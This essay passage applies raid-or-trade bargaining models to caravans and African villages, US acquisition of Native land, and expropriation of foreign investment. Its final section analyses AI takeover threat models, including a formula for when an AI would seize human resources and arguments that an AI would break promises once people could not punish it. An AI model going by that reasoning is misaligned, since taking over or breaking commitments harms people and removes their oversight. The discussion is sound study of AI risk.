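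In Leeson's model, the village moves first, either building up a large stock of goods or producing little more than it needs to live on. The caravan then stays at home, trades or plunders. Leeson ranks the payoffs but doesn't give numbers, so the numbers below are only meant to fit his ranking. The village's payoff is listed first.

| | Caravan stays at home | Caravan trades | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
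| Large stock | (4, 3) | (5, 6) | (-4, 8) |
| Small stock | (2, 3) | (3, 0) | (-2, 1) |

The caravan will raid a large stock, because it gets 8 by plundering and only 6 by trading. A small stock is not worth the journey, so the village keeps little and the caravan stays at home. The village then gets 2 and the caravan gets 3, although trade could have given them 5 and 6.

Credit can solve this problem. The caravan hands over its cloth and gin first, and the villagers gather rubber to pay for them later. The village still has almost nothing to steal when the caravan arrives, but the caravan can buy rubber that hasn't been gathered yet. Because the caravan has to wait for the rubber, the trade is worth 6δ to it, which is better than staying at home if δ is above one half.

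Credit reverses the order of moves in the resin trade, so the merchant pays first and has to trust the villager. It also gives him a reason to keep her alive and to stop other caravans from robbing her, because she can't gather what she owes him if she is dead. The villagers mostly took payment in goods they soon used up, such as tobacco and alcohol, so a caravan could not come back and seize the goods. Leeson (2005), in *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy*, adds that the villagers repaid in instalments, which gave the caravan a reason to behave well on each visit.

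The model explains less well why the villagers repaid. Leeson assumes that a caravan will plunder a village that defaults, so the village loses its small stock, worth 2 in the table. But he gives the village the full 5 when it repays, as if gathering the rubber took no effort. If that effort reduced the villagers' payoff by more than 2, they would do better to default. They may have repaid to get more credit, but Leeson says his model does not rely on repeated play.

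### Tribute from the patient caravans

A village can't leave cattle or people in the forest as it can rubber. Suppose it has enough of them that plundering it is worth 4.5 to a caravan. Only caravans with a δ above 0.75 now prefer to trade on credit. The others raid it, including some that would have stayed at home if the village had owned less.

Leeson argues that such villages made the patient caravans pay for the damage done by the impatient ones. Before trading, a caravan had to give the headman tribute, which Leeson interprets as a risk premium, an extra charge for dealing with strangers who might be raiders. A caravan with a δ of 0.9 gets 5.4 from trading on credit and 4.5 from plunder, so it would pay up to 0.9 for permission to trade. If the village loses 2 in each raid and three caravans in ten are raiders, a tribute of about 0.86 from each of the others covers the losses. If half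 are raiders, the village would need 2 from each of the rest, more than they would pay.

Headmen often asked for things that would not attract raiders, such as an ox to eat at once or a watch that nobody on the coast wanted to buy.

The village's threat to refuse trade with caravans that won't pay tribute is hard to believe. If it turns away a patient caravan, the caravan's best alternative is to plunder it, so the village would have done better to trade without tribute. Leeson notes that the village loses less by refusing when most caravans are raiders anyway, but then there are few patient ones to tax. Some headmen could make caravans pay in other ways, such as by controlling the only canoe at a river crossing or refusing to supply guides, so some of what Leeson interprets as a risk premium may have been an ordinary toll.

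### The travellers' reports and the slave trade

Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders and others explorers or missionaries. The reports are good evidence that credit and tribute were common. One traveller, Paul Pogge, wrote that people would hardly gather anything unless a trader paid them in advance, and that traders then waited months or years for the goods. António Silva Porto, a prominent middleman, found that a caravan could not even buy food until it had given the headman some cloth. By the end of the century, legitimate exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth close to $4 million a year.

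The reports are weaker evidence that credit kept raiders away. Gatherers might have wanted payment in advance because they were poor, and they might have repaid slowly because elephants were hard to find. Leeson has no count of how many caravans traded and how many raided, and no accounts by the villagers. The travellers were also more likely to describe villages that had survived than those raiders had destroyed.

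His best evidence is that the sources rarely mention credit in the first half of the century but often do in the second, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves as the main goods. We would expect this if credit protected villages only when caravans wanted things that villagers had yet to gather.

Credit gave little protection against the worst violence. Leeson accepts that it was not especially effective against caravans looking for slaves, because a village cannot keep its stock of people low. Ships had carried captives from the Angolan coast to the Americas for about three centuries. Slave trading became illegal in Angola in 1836, but caravans continued to sell people, illegally on the coast and to other African communities.

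Debt could put people in danger. Leeson cites a trader, Hassani, who got a chief into debt and took ten men and ten goats when the chief couldn't pay. At the settlement of Kwakasongo, caravan members received no wages but could loot the surrounding country for food and slaves. Trading caravans often used slaves to carry their goods. Trade in rubber and ivory survived, but many people in the region were not safe.

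### Why the United States bought land, and why it stopped

The United States at first bought land from Native nations partly because it could not easily take the land by force. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that war on behalf of a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical alternative to wars that the colonizing powers could not win. After 1812, the balance of population shifted in the settlers' favour.

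*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) modelled disputes over land as a choice between fighting and negotiating. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that the choice depends on the relative costs of the two. The price of land depends on what each side expects to happen if they fight.

Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to the settlers. If they have an even chance of winning a war that would cost them 30, fighting is worth 20 to them, so they would pay up to 80 for the land. If their chance of winning rises to 90 per cent and the cost falls to 10, fighting is worth 80, and they would pay at most 20.

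The settlers still prefer to buy in the second case, and a nation that expects to lose the war would usually rather sell. Greater strength should therefore have made land cheaper without causing more wars. Anderson and McChesney gave other reasons for the increase in fighting. As the frontier moved west, settlers met nations that followed the bison herds, and it was harder to establish who owned the land and could sell it. More importantly, the United States acquired a large standing army. When settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on a local militia, they bore much of the cost. An army transferred that cost to taxpayers. It also created professional soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare", as Anderson and McChesney put it in a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

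In the example, if the army fights for the settlers at no cost to them, war is worth 90 to the settlers, and they will pay only 10 for the land. If the people who decide on war also gain 15 from it in promotions and budgets, war is worth 105 to them, and they would rather fight for the land than receive it free.

Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles, and Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper summary of their results. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. After the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties ceased.

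The counts only partly fit the theory. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830, before the wars that created the large standing army. Treaties also stopped partly for a legal reason. Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, after the United States had ratified about 368 treaties since 1778, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Treaty counts leave out the Native land that the government went on acquiring through statutes and presidential orders.

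### Worse terms without a war

A count of treaties also leaves out their terms. In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling used statistical methods to compare the wording of almost 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911. He found that he could place them on a single scale of harshness, according to the land and resources that Native nations had to give up.

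Spirling found that the president's loss of the power to negotiate treaties in 1871 had little effect on their terms. In a later summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) dates the crucial change to the 1820s, when the United States was becoming more powerful and Native nations weaker. Terms therefore got worse while treaties still far outnumbered battles, as the bargaining example predicts, because a stronger buyer offers less even if nobody fights. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, also concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the price of Native land.

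The scale measures what the treaties demanded, so a generous treaty that the government later broke still counts as generous. It is also hard to separate military power from everything else that changed in the 1820s, including the number of settlers who wanted land.

In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades accepts Anderson and McChesney's finding that the United States took few acres by direct force, but rejects a sharp division between raiding and trading. He describes a range of methods between the two, which the government combined to get land as cheaply as possible. Settlers helped lower the price by spreading disease and depleting the game that Native people hunted. The law also lowered the price, because the Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) that only the United States could acquire Native land, so a Native nation could not invite rival buyers to bid. Earlier laws had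 also barred private purchases, so this restriction alone cannot explain why terms worsened in the 1820s.

### How the bargains broke

Native nations usually gave up land first and then had to rely on the government to deliver what it had promised in return. This order of moves matches the running game and is the reverse of the African villagers' arrangement. The government often paid in annuities, yearly sums that were still due long after the nations had given up the land.

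In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties. They agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The U.S. Senate then refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators argued that miners would invade the reservations as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army could not keep them out.

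The United States government struggled to keep its own citizens off Native land. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted Americans from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations in the 1780s, only for more to arrive. By 1786, several nations had formed an alliance in response. Models of a strong and a weak party usually treat each as a single player, but here the strong side's leaders made promises that did not stop their own citizens from moving onto the land.

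Later agreements often reduced the territory that earlier ones had guaranteed. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains gives the Lakotas' surrender of the Black Hills in 1877 as an example of an agreement obtained by fraud and duress.

### Wanting output and wanting land

A caravan that killed its debtors lost the rubber they owed it, but the United States mainly wanted land, which its own settlers could farm without the previous inhabitants. A Native nation could refuse to sell, but its continued presence was of little value to the United States and often hindered settlement. In the running game, the United States corresponds to a merchant who wants the grove and has his own people to tap the trees.

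Comparisons within each case suggest that the strong side's aims mattered a good deal. Credit worked better against caravans seeking rubber than against those seeking slaves. In the 1830s, the United States wanted Native communities in both Georgia and Michigan to move west. Georgia had valuable farmland and newly discovered gold, and the army forced the Cherokee out. In Michigan, where settlers had less use for the land, only 651 of about 8,000 Native people moved.

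The two cases also differ in how the strong side's advantage changed over time. Leeson assumes the caravans were always stronger by about the same amount, whereas the United States kept gaining strength. Repeated dealings are much less reliable when the advantage grows. Suppose the merchant recruits more men every year, and both sides know that in ten years he will be able to seize more than any honest deal could give him. That date works like a known last season, so trade unravels back to the present. If nobody knows the date, the chance that it will come soon works like a lower δ.

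The number of buyers also differed. African villagers could often deal with several caravans, and one traveller complained that people with regular access to the coast had so much cloth that they asked more than he could pay. Leeson expects that a caravan with no competitors would have paid barely enough to make trade worthwhile.

With so few cases, we cannot tell how much each of these differences contributed. Spirling's 600 documents all involve the same strong party, so we can learn much less from them than from agreements with many different strong parties. Leeson also chose a region where trade had continued. Where raiders destroyed trade, there would be no credit or tribute to study.

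Other cases could help to separate the explanations, especially those where the strong side wanted output and was also gaining power. Leeson notes that a strong party may earn more by ruling a weaker one than by raiding it occasionally. In the Congo Free State, the colony that King Leopold II of Belgium controlled from 1885, officials wanted the same wild rubber as the caravans. A passing caravan could not steal rubber that was still in the forest, but the officials had soldiers stationed in the country and took villagers hostage to make others gather it.

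## Foreign investors and governments that can expropriate them

Unlike the villagers of the Congo Free State, who had no say in whether Leopold's officials came, a foreign company that opens a copper mine chooses to put its property where a stronger party can take it. The host government controls the land, the courts and the police, so if it expropriates the mine, meaning it takes it without fair compensation, the company cannot take it back by force. The company can, however, refuse to invest any more.

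A foreign investor's position with a government that can expropriate it is close to the villager's position with the merchant. The stakes are much higher than in a laboratory, because a government can gain more from one seizure than from years of taxes. Researchers have counted hundreds of seizures, far more than the handful of medieval embargoes that historians can describe in detail.

### The obsolescing bargain

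Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so a host government that needs its money and skills has to offer attractive terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it. Suppose the mine cost $500 million to build and earns $100 million a year above its running costs. The company will keep it open at any tax below $100 million a year, even if it never recovers the construction cost. The host can therefore raise the tax to nearly that amount without losing the mine.

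An investor loses bargaining power once its capital is sunk in the host country. The economist Raymond Vernon named this the obsolescing bargain in 1971. It happens in rich countries too. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

Host governments usually want a second mine, which gives them a reason not to expropriate the first. If a government cared only about the mine it already had, companies would foresee expropriation and stay away, as the villager does when she will meet the merchant only once.

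### What the host loses by seizing

Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, worked out how much a company can safely invest when its only protection is the host government's desire for future investment. In the basic model, which Thomas and Worrall (1990) set out in a working paper of the same title, the company invests at the start of each round and the investment wears out by the end. The host sees the output and decides whether to take the agreed payment or seize all the output. If it seizes everything, the company never invests there again, and the host cannot run the business alone.

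Let Y be this round's output, t the payment due to the host, and V the value of everything the host expects from the next round onward. The host keeps the agreement if

t + δV ≥ Y.

This has to hold in every round, however good the output turns out to be. The company must also expect a profit from continuing, or it will leave.

This example uses their model with no randomness in output. All sums are in millions of dollars, and output is 20 times the square root of the investment. The efficient investment is 100, because each million invested beyond that adds less than a million to output. It produces 200, a gain of 100 for the two sides to share. A round lasts several years, so the host's δ is only 0.6.

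If the company invests 100 from the beginning, it has to pay the host 80 every round to prevent a seizure. That leaves the company 20 a round, worth 50 in total at the same δ. It can do better by investing only 36 and paying 48, which leaves it 36 a round, worth 90. It does better still by starting small and making the host wait:

| Round | Company invests | Output the host could seize | Company pays the host | Value to the host of keeping the deal | Value to the company of continuing |
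|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 128 |
| 2 | 39 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 111 |
| 3 and after | 100 | 200 | 83 | 208 | 42 |

In round 1 the host can seize 75 or wait for payments of 83 a round that begin two rounds later. Waiting is also worth 75, so the host is just willing to keep the deal. By round 2 the payments are closer and worth 125, so the company can safely invest more. Investment starts low because the payments are still too distant to deter the host from seizing a larger amount, and it rises as they get closer. The lender in Ray's model postpones the borrower's rewards for the same reason.

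The company's prospects get worse as the host's improve. The deal is worth 128 to the company at the start but only 42 by round 3. Both sides agreed to these terms at the outset, though an observer might conclude that the host had used its growing power to break the original bargain. The host gets more later because the prospect of those gains kept it from expropriating the company earlier. Tax holidays, which spare a new investor from tax for its first few years, fit this pattern.

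In this example, investment can eventually reach the efficient level of 100 if the host is patient enough (δ of at least 0.5). If the host is less patient, investment levels off below 100. If plant and machinery last longer than one round, the host can also seize what remains of them, so the company has to promise the host more.

Thomas and Worrall also allowed for renegotiation after a seizure. In an example equivalent to this one, the δ needed for efficient investment rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 when the company's worst threat is to return to the terms it likes best. A very patient host then gets at least two thirds of the gains. A threat that the company would abandon after a few years therefore protects it much less than a permanent one.

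### When the host can run the business itself

The assumption that the host cannot manage the project alone matters. *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, a later model of the same problem, concludes that investment lasts only if the government is sufficiently worse than the investor at running the project.

The host's seizure value is the steady profit it could make each round after a seizure. In the example, if this value is above about 33, a third of what the two sides could gain together, investment can no longer reach 100. If it is above 60, the company cannot safely invest at all. The seizure value has the same effect as the merchant's ability to strip the villager's trees.

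Companies try to keep the seizure value low. Thomas and Worrall describe companies that put different stages of production in different countries, or used technology that was hard to operate without outside help. Others held back something the host would still want. Chemical companies built plants in stages, though this made little engineering sense, so that they would have something new to offer when the host demanded better terms. When Imperial Oil resumed a tar sands project in Canada in the 1980s, it planned to invest in six separate stages.

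### Whether more investment is safer

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a larger investment today gives the host more to seize. In *Direct Investment*, Cole and English modelled a small developing country with many foreign investors whose capital lasts for years. They found, apparently in contradiction, that more investment makes expropriation less likely under reasonable assumptions.

In Cole and English's model, the only penalty for expropriation is the loss of all future foreign investment, which reduces what the host country's own resources can earn. The penalty is larger for a country whose workers earn high wages because they use a lot of foreign machinery. Cole and English also distinguish desperate governments, which seize assets because they need money at once, usually in bad times, from opportunistic ones, which seize assets when they are worth most. More investment seems likely to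 do most to prevent desperate seizures, because a richer country is less often desperate.

The two results are compatible because a host that expropriates gains the existing stock of foreign capital but risks losing future investment. If a company expands its mine but nobody expects further investment, the host has more to gain by seizing it. If the host can expect a large foreign sector for decades, it also has more to lose.

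Small investors may together invest too much or too little, even if each makes a sensible choice, because each decides how much to invest without considering how that affects the safety of the others' investments.

### How often governments have seized foreign firms

Researchers usually count expropriation "acts". One act is the forced transfer of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Hajzler, in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, combined several researchers' counts for developing countries:

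| Period | Acts | Share in mining and oil | Share in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 136 | 28% | 26% |
| 1970–79 | 423 | 32% | 27% |
| 1980–89 | 17 | 18% | 24% |
| 1990–99 | 22 | 32% | 14% |
| 2000–06 | 27 | 37% | 15% |

Farming and services account for the rest. The percentages from 1980 onward rest on very few cases.

Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, extended the count and found 162 acts of expropriation in 44 countries between 1990 and 2014. Of these, 116 came in 2007 or later, an average of about 15 a year, compared with 42 a year in the 1970s. Venezuela accounted for almost a quarter of the 162. Expropriations became less frequent after 2011, but the count stops in 2014, so it doesn't show whether the decline lasted.

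Even when expropriation was near its peak, governments left most foreign property alone. In a study cited by Thomas and Worrall, Stephen Kobrin found that 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Those firms held 4.4 per cent of the book value of foreign-owned firms in the countries concerned. Another estimate is that governments seized nearly 20 per cent of foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, mostly in Cuba after its revolution.

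These figures probably understate how often governments break their promises, because a government can take much of an investment's value through taxes and regulation without taking ownership. They also leave out the mines and factories that companies never built because they expected to lose them, so a low rate of seizure may mean either that host governments are trustworthy or that companies avoid untrustworthy ones.

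### Why mines are riskier than factories

Mining and oil produced 6 or 7 per cent of output in the countries for which Hajzler had figures, but accounted for about a third of the seizures in most periods. That comparison exaggerates the danger to mines, because natural resources receive a larger share of foreign investment in countries that expropriate. Natural resources, including farming, made up 35 per cent of foreign investment in nine countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 16 per cent in 39 countries that had not.

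The gap between natural resources and manufacturing is smaller when seizures are compared with foreign investment instead of output. Between 1990 and 2006, about 41 per cent of seizures were in natural resources and 14 per cent in manufacturing. Manufacturing had 25 per cent of foreign investment in the nine expropriating countries. A dollar in natural resources was therefore about twice as likely as a dollar in manufacturing to be in an industry that the government seized. This is a rough estimate from few countries, but it points to a real difference.

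Prices are part of the explanation. Both of Hajzler's papers report that governments seize more when mineral prices are high. In the numerical example, suppose the price of the output unexpectedly doubles in round 3. The host can now seize 400, while the agreed payments are worth only 208. To prevent a seizure, the company would have to pay about 275 at once instead of 83. It could do this and still make a profit, but payments under mining contracts usually don't adjust nearly enough. Even a royalty that doubled with the price would bring the host only 167 that round.

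In Thomas and Worrall's model, payments adjust to every change in output, so the government never seizes the investment. Actual seizures partly reflect contracts that could not adjust in this way.

A mine is also easier to run without its builder than a factory whose products keep changing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries to test whether manufacturers, too, lose bargaining power to host governments after they invest. The terms depended on each side's bargaining power, but manufacturers did not inherently lose power over time as mining and oil companies do.

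In Thomas and Worrall's model, the host's share rises over time even though no capital is sunk for longer than a round, so they expect it to rise in manufacturing too unless something strong offsets it. There is some evidence of such an offset in the Mexican car industry, where local firms came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied on their behalf. A company that keeps supplying new technology may also renew its bargaining power faster than it loses it.

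### Investors who come back

The histories of Bolivia and Venezuela give some reason to doubt that investors stay away after a seizure. Bolivia expropriated Standard Oil in 1937, gave concessions to Gulf Oil in the 1960s and took those in 1969. After another round of private investment, it seized foreign oil companies' assets again in 2006. Venezuela nationalised the assets of Exxon, Shell and Gulf in the 1970s. It reopened its oil industry to foreign companies in the 1990s, and Exxon was among those that returned. The state later seized Exxon assets again.

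Hajzler argues that these investors were responding to favourable terms, not simply failing to learn. Venezuela had cut many royalties to 1 per cent of revenue, so a company could expect to profit in the years before the next seizure. His model suggests that such terms can also suit a country that is very likely to expropriate, because it can offer mineral rights cheaply and has no other easy way to attract capital.

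So the investors did punish the host, by demanding better terms for coming back. This punishment is much weaker than permanent withdrawal. It resembles the restitution that the villager can demand before she resumes trade, except that the company that gets the better terms may not be the one that suffered the loss.

Governments change, so the officials who seize a mine are often not the ones who promised to leave it alone, and they may think the promise was corrupt. Hajzler and Rosborough found that weak legal protection for investors was associated with more expropriation only in countries with above-average corruption. This correlation across countries cannot establish the cause, but they suggest that where the public cannot see the contract, officials can sell rights cheaply in return for bribes, and a later government then cancels the deal. In 2013, for example, Guinea took over an iron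 mining operation amid allegations that the company had bribed the country's previous dictator for the rights.

### Whether other investors leave

A host government that expropriates one company loses more if other companies leave too. In the example, a host that seizes one company's output in round 3 gets 200 instead of 83, a gain of 117. If only that company leaves, the host loses future payments worth 125, which is barely enough to deter it. If three others also leave, it loses 500. But if a new company takes over the site on the same terms, the host loses no future payments.

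Using investment data, Wellhausen (2012) found in *When Governments Break Contracts* that companies cut their investment after a government broke a contract with another company from the same home country. Companies from other countries were mostly indifferent. Companies that share a nationality often face the same political risks, and they have access to the same diplomats.

More than 130 interviews with foreign investors in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania also provided evidence that protests by companies of the same nationality were stronger and more effective where investors came from fewer countries. A government hosting investors from many countries can therefore expropriate one national group while keeping the others, much as a medieval ruler could rob one merchant guild while keeping its rivals.

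### Treaties, courts and home governments

Foreign investors have more protection than the villager because outsiders sometimes enforce their contracts. Thousands of international investment agreements are in force, and many let a company take a host government to arbitration. Governments faced more than 310 such public cases in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Wellhausen. Sykes, in *Economic Structure of International Investment Agreements*, argues that these agreements also help hosts, since investors who fear a broken promise charge more for their capital. In the numerical example, a host that could bind itself would get an investment of 100 from the first round, and the two sides together would gain 250 instead of about 203.

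Guzmán argues in *Bilateral Investment Treaties* that developing countries as a group may still lose from these treaties. Each has a strong incentive to sign, because a binding promise draws investors away from its rivals. But if none of them could make such promises, companies would have to commit their money before the final terms were settled, and host countries could get more from the companies.

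Arbitrators cannot collect the awards they grant. By March 2012, Argentina was six years late in paying two American companies awards that totalled $300 million, and President Obama suspended trade benefits for Argentina. The same year, after Argentina expropriated assets of the Spanish oil company Repsol, Spain said it would restrict fuel imports from Argentina. No company could impose such trade penalties by withdrawing, so a promise kept to an investor is not always evidence that withdrawal works.

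Outside punishment has not always worked either. In the 1960s, American law required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and did not settle within six months. The United States applied the rule once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the others, since it had no more aid to lose. Total withdrawal by an investor has the same weakness, because a company that has left can no longer influence the host.

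The company also has an advantage over the villager that does not depend on treaties. Thomas and Worrall assume a large firm with many independent projects. Such a firm can lose a mine in one country and make its next investment in another. It loses little by refusing to invest, so its threat to refuse is credible. A company whose whole business was in one country would find it much harder to stop investing there.

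## Whether human cooperation would be worth keeping

Bruges yielded to the German merchants because it wanted their trade, and caravans spared villages because they wanted rubber that nobody had gathered yet. A superintelligence might not want anything that people make, in which case it would lose nothing if they refused to work.

The argument about whether an AI would trade with people centres on comparative advantage, a standard reason economists give for thinking that even a much less productive partner has something to offer.

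### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* explains comparative advantage with two goods. A human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far better at both. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, and takes the human only as much as one. If the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, both save energy. The human uses 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video instead of 20.

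The AI's gain is 10 joules, which a 10-watt bulb uses in one second. If the AI uses more than that to explain what it wants and check the result, it is better off making the videos itself.

The AI would do better still by taking the human's energy. With 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. The essay adds that if the human could make a hundred videos a day and the world would last only one day, the AI would attempt the theft even with one chance in 50,000 of success. This leaves out the trade the AI would lose by trying. A day's trade saves it 1,000 joules and a day's stolen energy would give it 1,000,000, so it needs at least one chance in a thousand. Those are still very long odds, and they assume that the AI loses only the trade if the attempt fails.

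### The value of the deal and the value of taking over

Comparative advantage shows that two parties do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. A commenter on Simon Lermen's essay *Comparative advantage and AI* (2025) points out that it does not show that trading is better than killing the other party and taking its property. In the running game, comparative advantage implies that the merchant gains from buying resin, but it does not determine his seizure value.

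The theory also assumes that both parties will continue to exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A horse can do useful work and still not earn enough to pay for its hay. People also need land, food and sunlight, which an AI might put to other uses.

We can write the AI's choice as a comparison. Suppose it gains g a year from human cooperation, after subtracting the cost of dealing with people and what it could get without them. Taking the land and energy that people use would bring it u a year, at a one-off cost of F. The deal is worth g/(1 − δ) and the takeover is worth u/(1 − δ) − F, so the AI does better to keep the deal when

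g + (1 − δ)F ≥ u.

If g is 3, u is 4 and F is 20, an AI with a δ of 0.9 keeps the deal, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. At a δ of 0.99 it takes over, because 3 + 0.2 is less than 4. Patience made the merchant in the running game more honest, but it makes the AI more inclined to take over, because the AI bears the losses from a takeover once but benefits every year afterwards. If the AI can build machines that do people's work, g also falls, even if the AI never uses force.

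Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave people alone merely because their share of resources is small. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that much sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this with asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay, and he would not give $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to use that sunlight to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd.

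Because u is small, a small g would be enough. An AI that placed even a slight value on people or their work might leave the gap. The argument also assumes that the AI always wants more energy. Yudkowsky defends this assumption separately, arguing that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because those are more profitable.

### Trading with ants

Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or mending small cracks. We can't take these services by force, because the most we can do to ants is kill them and take their crumbs. Grace estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for $5 they could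 keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

She argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. A superintelligence could talk to people, so the communication obstacle would not apply.

Grace's argument shows that a large difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. But ants can do things that humans can't, and she accepts that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. Lermen adds that humans can't build robots as small and reliable as ants, whereas a superintelligence could build a better worker than a human. Grace thinks that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. This would save the AI at most the effort and resources needed to remove the creature, and people would need somewhere else to go.

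Another commenter on Lermen's essay extends the argument to mosquitoes. If we could make agreements with them, we would probably give them stored blood in return for not biting us, because that would be cheaper than exterminating them. Better technology might make extermination cheaper, but it should make stored blood cheaper too. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that more power always favours force. The reply in the same discussion is that a superintelligence would need to spend resources on killing people only once and could use their resources from then on. This is the effect of F in the comparison above.

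### Having a job and being missed

Lermen was responding to an online tool by Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind. The tool showed how humans and AIs would divide work if each did what it was comparatively best at. Lermen objected that the same reasoning would prove any weak party safe from any strong one. He also pointed out that the tool used ten humans and ten AIs, but developers can keep adding AIs.

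Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* calls this an attack on a position that nobody held, since Krier had said that comparative advantage was not enough to ensure that people flourish. But Dillon agrees that comparative advantage offers little protection. It explains who should do which task, not what anyone earns, and wages could fall towards zero. The number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe. Dillon thinks the two sides mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do, not about economics.

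The economists' case depends on computing power being scarce. In the example from Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, an AI that took over a radiologist's less routine tasks would have less capacity for reading thousands of other scans, so it may be better to leave those tasks to her. In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), as computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that this model is a formal version of the argument about ants.

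Restrepo's result also implies a limit on what an AI would lose if people stopped working. If $2 of computing power a day can replace a worker, the AI loses at most $2 a day when she stops working, once the replacement is running. If she needs $5 a day to live, her work can't pay for her upkeep.

Restrepo expects AI to take over all bottleneck work, which growth depends on, but thinks people may keep some of the supplementary work that growth does not depend on. As Fortune (2026) puts his argument, much of what people do isn't important enough to be worth automating. People might therefore stay employed and still have very little bargaining power, because the economy could do without the work left to them.

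*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives a more hopeful reason to think that people will avoid the fate of horses. Humans own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on services from other humans. Dillon suggests that people may always prefer a person for work such as sport, entertainment and companionship. This demand could support wages for as long as humans own the AIs, but it gives an AI with its own aims no reason to let them remain the owners.

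### Telling which AI would keep its word

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares consider a bargain with a young AI that humans could still shut down. Humans would let it become a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to spend a good part of its resources on a future humans would like.

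Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break its promise, because by then nobody could punish it. They also doubt that it would have anything like human honour. They think humans keep some promises that no longer benefit them because natural selection could produce a general dislike of cheating more easily than a habit of cheating only when it is safe. They see no reason why AI training would take the same shortcut.

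Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI has every reason to want an honest bargain, because a reckless developer is two months away from building a rival that would destroy both the AI and humanity. The bargain still fails, because people can't tell an AI that would keep its word from one that would not. They compare people in this position to someone considering a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one is worth nothing, so she should buy only if the chance that it works is at least 80 per cent. But a dealer who sees that she can't judge cars will bring out the broken ones, so she can't estimate that chance from the average quality of used cars. An AI could offer people tools for checking its intentions, but they would have to trust the tools.

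The AI might make the promise sincerely and still see things differently once it is far more capable, much as adults do not feel bound by what they promised at age four.

Years of good conduct while an AI is weak would not show that it would keep cooperating as a superintelligence, because becoming one raises the stakes in one large jump, as gaining access to the whole grove does for the merchant.

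Yudkowsky and Soares accept that agents can make binding deals if they can read each other's reasoning. MIRI researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs. Humans can't examine an AI like this, let alone the superintelligence it might become. If superintelligences can examine one another, they would also have little need for a reputation earned by treating people honestly.

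If human cooperation stays valuable, it matters much less that an honest AI is hard to identify. The villager needs only a patient merchant who wants next season's resin and can't get it by force, even if that merchant isn't honest by nature. So the argument about promises depends heavily on the separate claim that human cooperation would not stay valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* that people would survive only if they were useful to the AI or it cared about them, and that they could not stay useful because it would find more efficient uses for their matter and energy. This is plausible for very advanced technology, but it leaves open how long people would remain useful.

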